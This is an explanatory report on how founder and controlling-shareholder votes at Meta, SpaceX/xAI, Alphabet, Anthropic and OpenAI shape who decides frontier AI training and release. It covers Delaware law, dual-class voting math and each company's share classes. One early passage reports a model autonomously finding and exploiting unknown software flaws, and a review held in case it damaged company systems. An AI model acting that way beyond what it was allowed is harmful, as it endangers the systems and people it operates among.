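# Founder and controlling-shareholder power over frontier AI safety decisions

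## How shareholder votes lead to decisions about AI safety

A founder-controlled AI company is one where a single founder, or a small group of founders, can decide the shareholder votes. Founder control matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. At Meta, SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) and Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), founders hold most of the votes but a smaller share of the equity. Anthropic and OpenAI divide control between people and mission bodies, which are trusts or foundations that have power over a company's board and no duty to maximize investors' returns.

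These companies make most safety decisions themselves. A safety decision is a choice to train, release, restrict, delay or withdraw a frontier model, or to change the company's rules for doing so. Governments have only begun to take part. The Center for American Progress (2026), a US policy institute, described a voluntary federal framework for frontier developers that the Trump administration reportedly finished in August and declined to publish.

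### One release and the people behind it

In early 2026, Anthropic had to decide what to do with Claude Mythos Preview. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, a skill that can be used to patch software or break into it. Anthropic released the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. It explained the decision that April in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Weeks earlier, it had held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely, in case the model damaged the company's systems.

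According to a footnote in the card, Anthropic's safety policy did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. The card's account of the release uses "we" throughout and does not name anyone who made the choice.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from July 8, 2026, gives the "ultimate determination" on risk assessments and the resulting deployment plans to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the mission body that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, after they have decided. They need approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger competitors' models already create.

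That version came after the Mythos decision. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison of five developers by a nonprofit that grades them on safety, had already listed the same two officers as making Anthropic's go/no-go decisions. They probably made the Mythos Preview decision too, although they may not have followed the policy's procedure, since the policy did not require the restriction.

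Meta formally assigns deployment decisions to executives below the chief executive. One passage of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* says the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves a model for deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Meta's board oversees product and regulatory compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bars deployment while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It has a Safety Advisory Group make recommendations but names no final approver, and it refers readers to a second document for the details. Outside OpenAI's management, a committee of its nonprofit foundation can also halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring.

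This vagueness is common. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists a lack of "clear decision authority" among the weaknesses of the five developers' frameworks.

These release procedures do not mention shareholders, who instead influence decisions through company law. Delaware's law is the usual reference because so many large American companies incorporate there. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board directs a corporation's business unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The bylaws or the board determine how the company chooses its officers, including the chief executive. Shareholders elect the directors, normally every year, under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it. By default, the candidates with the most votes win, so a person with more than half of the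 votes can usually fill every seat.

Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and can dismiss him or her. The chief executive decides on a model's release, or chooses the person who does.

### Votes, office and personal authority

A founder's power over a release can come from shareholder votes, from being chief executive or from personal authority, and people who discuss founder control often treat these as the same thing. Votes give the power to choose directors. A chief executive can approve a release, assign computing power and hire the head of safety, for as long as the board allows. Personal authority, which is not written into any charter, is the willingness of staff to follow someone or to leave with them.

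A chief executive can run a company without controlling the shareholder vote. Elon Musk has been in that position at Tesla, where every share carries one vote. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, quote him as saying he did not want to be "building a robot army here and then being ousted" on the advice of firms that tell investors how to vote. Sam Altman had no controlling stake in OpenAI when its board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. At Alphabet, the founders control the shareholder vote but someone else is chief executive.

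Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains that only shareholders, not fellow directors, can remove a director. If a board dismisses its chief executive over a reckless release, that person may therefore remain a director.

Under the Delaware Code, a person is a controlling stockholder if they hold a majority of the votes for directors or have the right to choose a majority of the directors. A person with at least one third of the votes also qualifies if they have managerial authority over the company and the combination gives them power equivalent to a majority holder's. A chief executive with 35% of the votes may therefore be a controlling stockholder, while a passive investor with the same share is not.

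### How a small stake becomes a majority

Each share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise, and the Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* allows a charter to create classes with full, limited or no voting powers. A company with a dual-class structure has two or more classes of shares with different numbers of votes per share. Founders and other insiders usually keep the high-vote shares, and the public buys the rest. At SpaceX, the high-vote shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one, according to Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026).

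Unequal voting rights used to be unusual among companies in the United States. Adams and Ferreira found that about 10% of companies going public there in 2000 had them, compared with about 35% in 2025. They also found that founder-led, venture-backed technology companies account for much of the recent rise.

Simple arithmetic gives the effect on control. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *a* of the equity, all of it in shares with *k* votes each, and everyone else owns one-vote shares. For every share in the company, the founder casts *ka* votes and the others cast 1 − *a*. The founder's share of the votes is then:

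**ka / (ka + 1 − a)**

A founder who owns 13.4% of a company's equity in shares with ten votes each controls about 61% of the votes if all other shares have one vote. This is close to Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta. The founder's shares carry 10 × 0.134 = 1.34 units of voting power and the other shares carry 0.866, so the founder's fraction is 1.34 / 2.206 = 0.607.

The founder has exactly half the votes when *ka* = 1 − *a*, or *a* = 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per share, that is 1/11, or 9.1% of the equity, and any larger stake gives the founder a majority. The table gives the stakes at which a holder of ten-vote shares reaches other important voting thresholds. It also gives the voting gap, which is the difference between the holder's share of the votes and share of the economic value.

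| Share of equity | Share of votes | Voting gap (percentage points) | Why the level matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 33.3% | 28.6 | Delaware's minimum for control through votes plus management |
| 9.1% | 50.0% | 40.9 | Anything above this elects the board |
| 13.4% | 60.7% | 47.3 | The worked example |
| 16.7% | 66.7% | 50.0 | Some charters require two thirds for major changes |

The formula also shows how much outside money a founder can raise before losing control. If a founder owns 20 of a company's 100 shares, and those 20 carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, the founder has 200 votes against 80. The company can sell another 120 one-vote shares, more than doubling its share count, before the other shareholders have as many votes as the founder. This lets an AI company raise a lot of money for ever larger training runs while its founder keeps control.

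The formula overstates a founder's share of the votes whenever other people also hold high-vote shares, as a small group of insiders does at SpaceX. Adams and Ferreira put Musk's share of SpaceX's cash flow rights at about 42% and his share of the votes at more than 80%, while the formula would give 88%. The formula also describes only a single moment. A sunset clause, which is a charter term that ends special voting rights after a set time or event, can change the result later.

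Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange let a company claim controlled-company status when one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors. The company still needs an independent audit committee, but it doesn't need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees on pay and nominations. The status gives the controlling shareholder no extra votes, but it affects which directors discuss a dangerous model, because the company can fill most board seats with its own executives and the founder's associates. Controlled companies might not use this freedom. Adams and Ferreira found that the boards of dual-class companies looked much like other boards, apart from the greater presence of founders.

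### Acting between elections, and the duties that remain

A shareholder with a majority of the votes doesn't have to wait for the annual meeting to act. Unless the company's charter forbids it, the Delaware Code lets shareholders act by written consent, which means signing a document instead of voting at a meeting. The signers need only hold as many votes as they would need at a meeting with every share present. They must notify the other shareholders promptly afterwards but don't have to warn them beforehand. A majority can normally remove directors without giving a reason, so a founder with 61% of the votes could replace the whole board in one day.

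A company's charter can limit shareholders' power to remove directors. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can usually remove them only for cause. A charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. A body set up to protect the company's mission can hold such shares and choose directors without owning much of the company.

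When none of these limits applies and the majority holder is also chief executive, the directors who could dismiss the chief executive over a model release keep their seats only as long as the chief executive wants them to.

Directors still owe the company and its shareholders duties of care and loyalty. Care means informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of their own. These duties are the same for a director the founder picked, whatever the founder wants. But they leave directors wide discretion over safety decisions. Courts seldom second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith and on reasonable information, and the Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and experts. A board that reads and accepts a risk report from the company's safety staff has mostly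 met its duty of care.

Controlling shareholders face a narrower rule. They owe money damages only for disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit, not for carelessness alone. Delaware's special procedures for controllers cover their deals with the company and benefits that other shareholders do not get. Releasing a risky model usually enriches or harms all shareholders together, so those procedures would seldom apply. They are better suited to cases where a founder sells one of his companies to another.

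Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that such a board could dismiss its chief executive for the public's sake, openly expect a massive loss of shareholder value, and still win in court if it had used a reasonable process to weigh the two. This is one commenter's reading of the law, and no decided case supports it. Even if it is right, public benefit status only permits directors to put safety first, so whoever elects the directors can still choose people who won't.

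### Which safety decisions control can reach

Shareholders do not vote directly on AI safety decisions, but a controlling shareholder can influence every kind of safety decision through the board and the chief executive. These decisions include whether to begin or stop a training run, whether to release a model to everyone or only to selected partners, how long to delay for more testing, and whether to withdraw a model after an incident. They also include decisions that outsiders rarely see, such as how freely staff may use an unreleased model. Anthropic, in its recommendations for the whole industry, proposes that at very high levels of capability, internal controls should prevent even a company's chief executive from bypassing the rules on use.

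Shareholders also do not vote on the safety framework itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updates, under the Chief AI Officer's supervision. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and presents material changes to the foundation's safety committee "for oversight", wording that does not give the committee a veto. Shareholders at a listed company can put a proposal about AI risk on the ballot, but such proposals are usually advisory, and a board may ignore one that passes.

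Besides electing directors, shareholders vote on structural changes: charter amendments, mergers, the sale of nearly all the company's assets, and dissolution. Such a vote can matter more for safety than any single model release, even if the proposal doesn't mention a model. A merger can put an AI developer under a different controlling shareholder, and a charter amendment can remove a mission body's right to elect directors unless the charter protects that right with a separate vote.

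## Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet: founders who hold the votes

### Meta

Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had enough votes to approve a new company charter in October 2026 without a shareholder meeting. The charter creates Class C stock, which has no votes. Seven of Zuckerberg's holding companies approved it by written consent on October 20, and Meta did not ask anyone else to vote. Those seven companies held 315.8 million shares with ten votes each, or 56.1% of all the votes, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), the notice to its other shareholders. The charter takes effect on January 19, 2027.

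Zuckerberg controls about 60.6% of Meta's votes and owns about 13.4% of its equity, as Gerut reported in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (2026). Most of his shares are Class B, with ten votes each, while the public trades Class A shares, with one vote each. A Class B share becomes a Class A share when he sells it, so he cannot pass its extra votes to a buyer.

New Class A shares dilute Zuckerberg's votes, whether Meta issues them to pay staff, buy companies or raise money. Buybacks of Class A shares increase his share of the votes, and they helped raise it from 53.7% in 2013 to its present level. Meta spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025, but AI spending has interrupted them, and by October 2026 the company had bought back no shares for four quarters. It recorded $21 billion in stock-based pay in the first nine months of 2026.

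In the previous section's example, the founder holds 13.4% of the equity in ten-vote shares. Suppose the company sells new shares equal to 20% of those it already has, and the founder buys none. If the new shares carry one vote each, the founder's fraction of the votes falls to 1.34 / (2.206 + 0.2), or 55.7%. If they carry no votes, the founder's fraction doesn't change.

| | Founder's equity | Founder's votes | Voting gap (percentage points) |
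|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 13.4% | 60.7% | 47.3 |
| After selling one-vote shares | 11.2% | 55.7% | 44.5 |
| After selling non-voting shares | 11.2% | 60.7% | 49.6 |

Even if Meta issued new shares with one vote each, Zuckerberg would keep a majority of the votes until the new shares reached about 47% of the existing ones. According to Gerut, Meta's filing valued that much stock at about $700 billion. Zuckerberg could therefore have let Meta sell a great deal of ordinary stock and still elected every director.

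### Why Meta's directors agreed to non-voting shares

Meta's board gave the negotiations with Zuckerberg to a special committee of independent directors. One member was Tony Xu, DoorDash's chief executive, who disclosed that he was a personal friend of Zuckerberg's but said this would not impair his judgment. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee met 33 times over eight months. At one point the members discussed resigning if they could not reach an agreement.

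The committee's main reason was the cost of AI. In May, managers had presented forecasts in which Meta needed to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as fall 2026. Zuckerberg told the committee he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power. The committee accepted that Meta had enough money for its current needs but wanted to raise more before competitors could "saturate various funding options". It named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies drawing on the same investors.

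The other pressure came from California's Proposition 40, a proposed one-time tax of 5% on billionaires' net worth, which went to voters on November 3, 2026. Gioino (2026) estimated in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* that Zuckerberg could owe $12 billion. He would probably have had to sell shares to pay it, and each Class B share he sold would have lost nine of its ten votes. The committee found that he was "not on the verge of losing voting control", but it identified the tax as the most important threat to that control.

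In August the committee offered to have Meta distribute non-voting shares only if the tax became law and Zuckerberg owed it, and only enough to cover his bill. He wanted a broader deal so that he would not have to negotiate again if another state or country proposed a similar tax. On September 6 he told the committee that he would need to start moving his residence out of California by mid-September. The directors considered it crucial for him to stay close to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the group that develops the company's most advanced models.

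Under the final agreement, every shareholder receives one Class C share for each share they hold, whether or not the tax passes. Zuckerberg agreed to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years, with some exceptions. He can sell 20% of his Class C shares immediately, but he can sell the rest only if he also sells or converts an equal number of voting shares, a restriction called stapling.

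Stapling matters because non-voting shares remove the minimum stake that a founder would otherwise need. Meta's distribution doubles the number of shares without adding any votes, so a founder who could sell all of the new shares would need only about 4.5% of the equity to hold half the votes, instead of 9.1%. Zuckerberg can't get that low by selling Class C alone, but each time Meta sells new Class C stock to investors, his equity share will still fall without reducing his votes.

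The committee negotiated limits on what Zuckerberg can sell, a promise about where he will live, and conditions on any later distributions of Class C, which depend on what Meta calls "extraordinary stock price targets". It did not get any reduction in his control. At a meeting on August 26, he questioned why the committee should try to preserve the existing ratio between his votes and his economic interest. He also had the votes to replace every director on the committee. Union pension funds and other shareholders have since sued in Delaware to stop the plan, as Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg* reported.

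Buyers of Class C stock will have no say over Meta's directors, and existing outside shareholders already have little. A proposal they all backed but Zuckerberg opposed would get about 39% of the votes. A letter published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, supported a proposal for Meta to report voting results by share class. Without that breakdown, outsiders can only estimate how many of the one-vote shares were voted against the founder.

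### SpaceX and xAI

Elon Musk now controls xAI, which develops the Grok models, through SpaceX. SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, less than a year after xAI had acquired the social network X. Musk controlled both companies in each deal. SpaceX went public on June 12 in an initial public offering (IPO) that raised $85.7 billion, so its public shareholders also own part of a frontier AI developer.

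SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), a version of its prospectus dated June 3, describes three classes of shares. Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten and Class C shares have none. SpaceX had no Class C shares outstanding at the IPO, but its charter already allows it to issue up to ten billion of them. Meta is adding a similar ability to issue nonvoting shares. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities.

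Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors on their own, rounded up to a whole number. This meant five seats on the board of eight that SpaceX planned at its IPO. The prospectus assigned them to Musk, SpaceX's president Gwynne Shotwell, the investors Antonio Gracias and Luke Nosek, and the Google executive Donald Harrison. Holders of all voting shares elect the remaining directors together, and Musk has a majority of those votes too. The venture capitalist Roelof Botha joined the board as one of these directors on June 16, according to Reuters' *Space Exploration Technologies* (2026). With nine seats on the board, Class B holders still elect five directors.

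SpaceX is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and has chosen to use some of the exemptions that status allows. Its committee on pay and nominations includes Gracias, whom the board did not classify as independent. The board classified five of its original eight members as independent, including two of the Class B directors.

The most unusual rule is in SpaceX's charter, which allows Musk's removal as chief executive, chairman or director only if holders of a majority of the Class B shares, voting separately, approve it. Musk held about 91.6% of those shares after the IPO. Fortune (2026) reported that investors wrote to the company before the IPO to object that, "as a mathematical matter", only Musk could remove himself.

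Musk's protection goes further than Zuckerberg's. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, though he could quickly replace them all. Before he did, they could at least halt a model release, and the dismissal would be public. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk. They can still vote against one of his plans, but he can remove the five Class B directors without giving a reason. The prospectus also makes management, which Musk leads, directly responsible for assessing and managing risk, while the board has an oversight role.

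Musk's control would also survive a much larger dilution than Zuckerberg's could. Class B holders can elect most of the board for as long as any Class B shares exist, however few of the company's total votes they carry, so Musk needs only a majority of the Class B shares. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter lists 5.33 billion Class B shares as of October 15. If Musk's holdings had not changed since June, other people owned only about 115 million of them. He could then sell nearly all of his stock, keep a little under 1% of the company's shares, and still choose most of the directors and block his own removal.

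Outside shareholders would also find it hard to put a proposal about AI on the ballot. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas law lets listed companies set high thresholds for shareholder proposals, which SpaceX's bylaws do. A shareholder must have held $1 million of voting shares, or 3% of them, for six months, and must then solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 20% of the votes, so nobody can reach 67% without soliciting Musk. The CII, an association of large American investors, warned before the IPO that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" in SpaceX's governance (CII 2026).

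### Why reports of Musk's votes differ

Published figures for Musk's share of the votes range from 79% to 85.1%. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) gave the lower figure, along with 42% of the equity. The higher one comes from the ownership table in SpaceX's prospectus. They differ mainly in how they treat two blocks of Class B stock:

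- Musk holds 1.3 billion restricted shares. They become fully his only if SpaceX meets certain performance targets and other conditions, but he can vote them now.
- He also has options to buy 350 million more shares. These carry no votes until he uses the options.

The prospectus's ownership table counts both blocks because securities rules treat options that a person can exercise within 60 days as shares the person already owns. Excluding both blocks gives 78.8% of the votes and 42.5% of the equity before the IPO. Reporters probably got 79% and 42% this way, although The Next Web did not explain its method.

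A measure of actual control should include the restricted shares but not the options. On that basis, SpaceX expected Musk to have 82.4% of the votes after the IPO, or 82.3% if its underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them. The IPO raised $85.7 billion, which matches SpaceX's forecast for the second case, so 82.3% is the right figure for June.

| Musk's share of the votes | Date | Restricted shares | Options |
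|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | Before the IPO | Probably left out | Probably left out |
| 85.1% | Before the IPO | Counted | Counted |
| 84.4% | After the IPO, as forecast | Counted | Counted |
| 82.3% | After the IPO | Counted | Left out |
| About 86% (estimate) | October 15, 2026 | Counted | Left out |

The October estimate combines the share counts in SpaceX's quarterly report with Musk's June holdings. His share of the votes seems to have risen even though SpaceX issued hundreds of millions of new one-vote shares. SpaceX probably issued many of these to buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, for which it had agreed to pay $60 billion in Class A stock. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) listed the acquisition among the sources of SpaceX's growing AI revenue. At the mid-August share price, $60 billion comes to about 425 million shares, which is close to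 the increase in Class A shares that conversions from Class B don't explain.

Those conversions had the larger effect. The number of Class B shares fell by about 361 million after the IPO, presumably because early investors and employees converted theirs to Class A shares. Each converted share lost nine votes. In a dual-class company, a founder who keeps high-vote shares while other insiders sell theirs can gain control without buying more shares.

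Musk's share of the equity is also uncertain. Reuters put it at 48.4% on June 30, including the restricted shares and the options. Musk objected that some of this stock "only vests on extremely crazy good outcomes for SpaceX" (Chowdhury, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*). By October, the same holdings came to about 45% of the outstanding shares without the options, and about 39% without the restricted shares as well. On any of these figures, Musk's equity in SpaceX is far larger relative to his votes than Zuckerberg's is in Meta.

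### Alphabet

Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet only when they vote together. In the spring of 2025, Page had about 27% of the votes and Brin about 25%, or about 52% combined. Together they owned roughly 12% of the equity. Their votes come from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each, or Class C shares, which Google introduced in 2014 and which carry none.

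Neither of Alphabet's founders alone reaches the one-third threshold in Delaware's definition of a controlling stockholder. If they disagreed about who should sit on the board, the other shareholders would decide between them. That could not happen at Meta or SpaceX, where one person holds a majority of the votes.

The founders' majority is also small. If they have 52% of the votes, new shares that increased Alphabet's total votes by only 4% would reduce them to half. Meta's special committee named Alphabet among the companies that had recently raised large amounts of capital. If Alphabet raised some of that money by selling Class A shares, the founders' majority may have shrunk since 2025. Selling non-voting Class C shares would not have changed it.

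Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in December 2019 but stayed on Alphabet's board. Sundar Pichai, already chief executive of Google, then took over Alphabet as well. Unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, Page and Brin have the votes but not the chief executive's job. To stop a model release that the chief executive wanted, they would have to persuade the board or change its members.

They may have easier ways to influence a release. Brin returned to regular work on Google's Gemini models after ChatGPT appeared, and staff are likely to listen to a founder who controls a quarter of the votes. That influence doesn't appear in any filing. Both men have left California, according to Gioino. Meta's directors tried for months to stop Zuckerberg from doing the same because he runs the company day to day.

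### Private developers

Much less is known about smaller developers because private companies don't have to publish who holds their votes. Information on three of them comes mainly from company registers and press reports from 2025, and later investment may have changed their ownership.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight models, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. According to Chinese company records from early 2025, its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, held about 84% of the company. With that much equity, he doesn't need high-vote shares to control it. He would also bear most of the financial loss from a bad decision, unlike Zuckerberg at Meta.

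Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, reportedly obtained stronger terms when she raised money for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Her board vote reportedly outweighed those of all the other directors combined. Members of the founding team reportedly held shares with 100 votes each and let her vote on their behalf. With 100 votes per share, a holder needs only about 1% of the equity for half of the votes. Her board vote would give her even more direct control, since the other directors could not outvote her on a release or on her own dismissal. Several of her co-founders have since left, and it isn't clear what happened to their votes.

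Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and became its chief executive in 2025. He clearly has great personal authority there, but the company has not disclosed how its votes are divided, and there is no public evidence that he holds a majority.

### Microsoft as a comparison

Microsoft, which also trains its own large models, has no controlling shareholder. Each share carries one vote, and the largest shareholders, the asset managers Vanguard and BlackRock, each have less than a tenth of the votes. Satya Nadella, the chief executive and chairman, owns well under 1% of the company.

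Nadella has a great deal of power over which models Microsoft releases, but it comes from his position as chief executive. If the directors dismissed him, he could not replace them by signing a written consent. He would need the support of shareholders who together own most of the company. Shareholders who wanted to change a safety decision that the board supported would face the same difficulty. In most years, the board chooses the candidates they vote on, and nobody runs against them. Dispersed ownership makes it easier for directors to dismiss a chief executive, but it doesn't give outside shareholders much direct influence over AI.

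The table compares the four listed companies, using the most recent figures above. SpaceX's figures are estimates that include Musk's restricted shares.

| Company | Share of equity | Share of votes | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg: 13.4% | Zuckerberg: 60.6% | Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| SpaceX | Musk: about 45% | Musk: about 86% | Musk, through a separate Class B vote for most seats and his overall majority for the rest | Class B holders only, which in practice means Musk |
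| Alphabet | Page and Brin: about 12% | Page and Brin: about 52% in spring 2025 | Page and Brin, if they agree | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree |
| Microsoft | No holder above 10% | No holder above 10% | Shareholders at large | The board |

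## Anthropic and OpenAI: control divided between people and mission bodies

An ordinary shareholder vote elects every director at Meta, three of seven at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. A mission body chooses most of the board at Anthropic (the Long-Term Benefit Trust) and at OpenAI (the OpenAI Foundation). Anthropic's seven co-founders decide most other shareholder votes through a special share they received in November 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has no comparable block of votes.

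### From the 2023 trust to founder votes

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. It gave the trust a special class of stock, Class T, with the right to elect a growing number of directors and, within four years, a majority of the board. The trustees were to have no financial interest in the company. The founders' shares carried no extra votes.

Press accounts differ on how many directors the trust elects, partly because the board used to have five seats instead of seven. The trust can now elect four of the seven directors, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, which cites the final prospectus and dates the right to February 2026. The trust had directors in all four seats for only about a month that spring, because it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, in April and another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. Kreps's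 seat was still empty on October 7, as the LessWrong writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to go public. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders would get extra votes for the first time, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. In September, the company asked its shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. It published the terms on October 26 and closed the IPO on November 20. The price was $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026).

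### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, describes five classes of common stock, two of which have only one share each. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on almost all shareholder decisions, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
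|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
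| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |

Class N shares keep Anthropic's largest business partners out of the general vote. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google's at 13.4%, before a small dilution from extra shares sold in the IPO. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the IPO. Class N shares generally become Class A shares and gain votes when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

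Partners can still have influence through contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A company that needs to reach a revenue target has a reason to release models sooner, whoever elects its directors. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

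### How the founders' share works

A high-vote share at Meta or SpaceX always carries ten votes, but the number of votes on the Anthropic founders' Class F share rises with the Class A total. If the Class A shares carry *V* votes in total, the Class F share carries (0.501 / 0.499) × *V*, or about 1.004*V*. When Anthropic issues a billion new Class A shares, the Class F share gains slightly more than a billion votes, so selling stock cannot dilute its share of the vote.

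The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. On that basis, the seven founders together own about a tenth of Anthropic. Their Class A shares probably add around 7 percentage points to the 50.1%, so they cast about 57% of the general vote if all seven agree.

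The founders could keep control with much less equity. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and the rules let a founder give away up to 98% and still help direct the Class F share. If all seven gave away 98%, they would together own about 0.2% of the company, instead of the 9.1% needed for control through ten-vote shares, and still direct 50.1% of the general vote. Founders may also keep the votes on shares they give to charity, since Rijo reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes the shares of two charities.

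Anthropic's founders have to act as a group, however. A majority of the Founder LLC's members decides how to vote the Class F share, so Dario Amodei needs three of the other six to agree with him. The number falls as members leave:

| Members left in Founder LLC | Members needed to direct 50.1% of the vote |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 or fewer | Class F lapses after 90 days |

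Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, is also a member. If both siblings were among the last three members, they could direct the majority of the general vote without anyone else's agreement. The other members are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic has often called a co-founder, is not a member.

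If the members cannot form a majority, the Class F votes follow the Class A votes in proportion. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favor a proposal and 40% oppose it, Class F adds 30.06 percentage points in favor and 20.04 against, so the overall result is also 60% to 40%. A deadlock among the founders therefore leaves the decision to Class A holders, who include the founders. On a yes-or-no question, seven members can deadlock only if at least one abstains, while six or four can also deadlock by splitting evenly.

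A founder leaves the LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus. Lichtenberg reports that Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained for 90 days. The Reuters report differs by counting the founders' successors as well as the founders.

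Each founder can name successors in a ranked, confidential list, as Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. If successors count toward the minimum of three, Class F could outlast every founder, and investors would not know in advance who would direct it. Class F would then lapse only if the founders or their successors failed to keep three places filled.

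If Class F lapses, public shareholders would decide the general vote, but they wouldn't control the board because the trust would still elect four of the seven directors. The board would also be divided into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Investors might therefore need several annual meetings to replace the other three directors.

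### The trust's seats and the people who fill them

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. Zinner reports that they serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and must give advance notice of appointments to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Daniela Amodei can sit on that committee because the trust's power to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a controlled company. The advance notice lets her comment on new trustees but not vote on them.

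Four of the trust's five places had occupants when Anthropic filed its prospectus:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

Anthropic intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety among other fields, but none of the four made a career in AI safety. The original trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, who left in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. This matters because the trustees must decide whether the directors they elected are handling a dangerous model well, and they may have to rely on Anthropic's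 staff to explain the danger.

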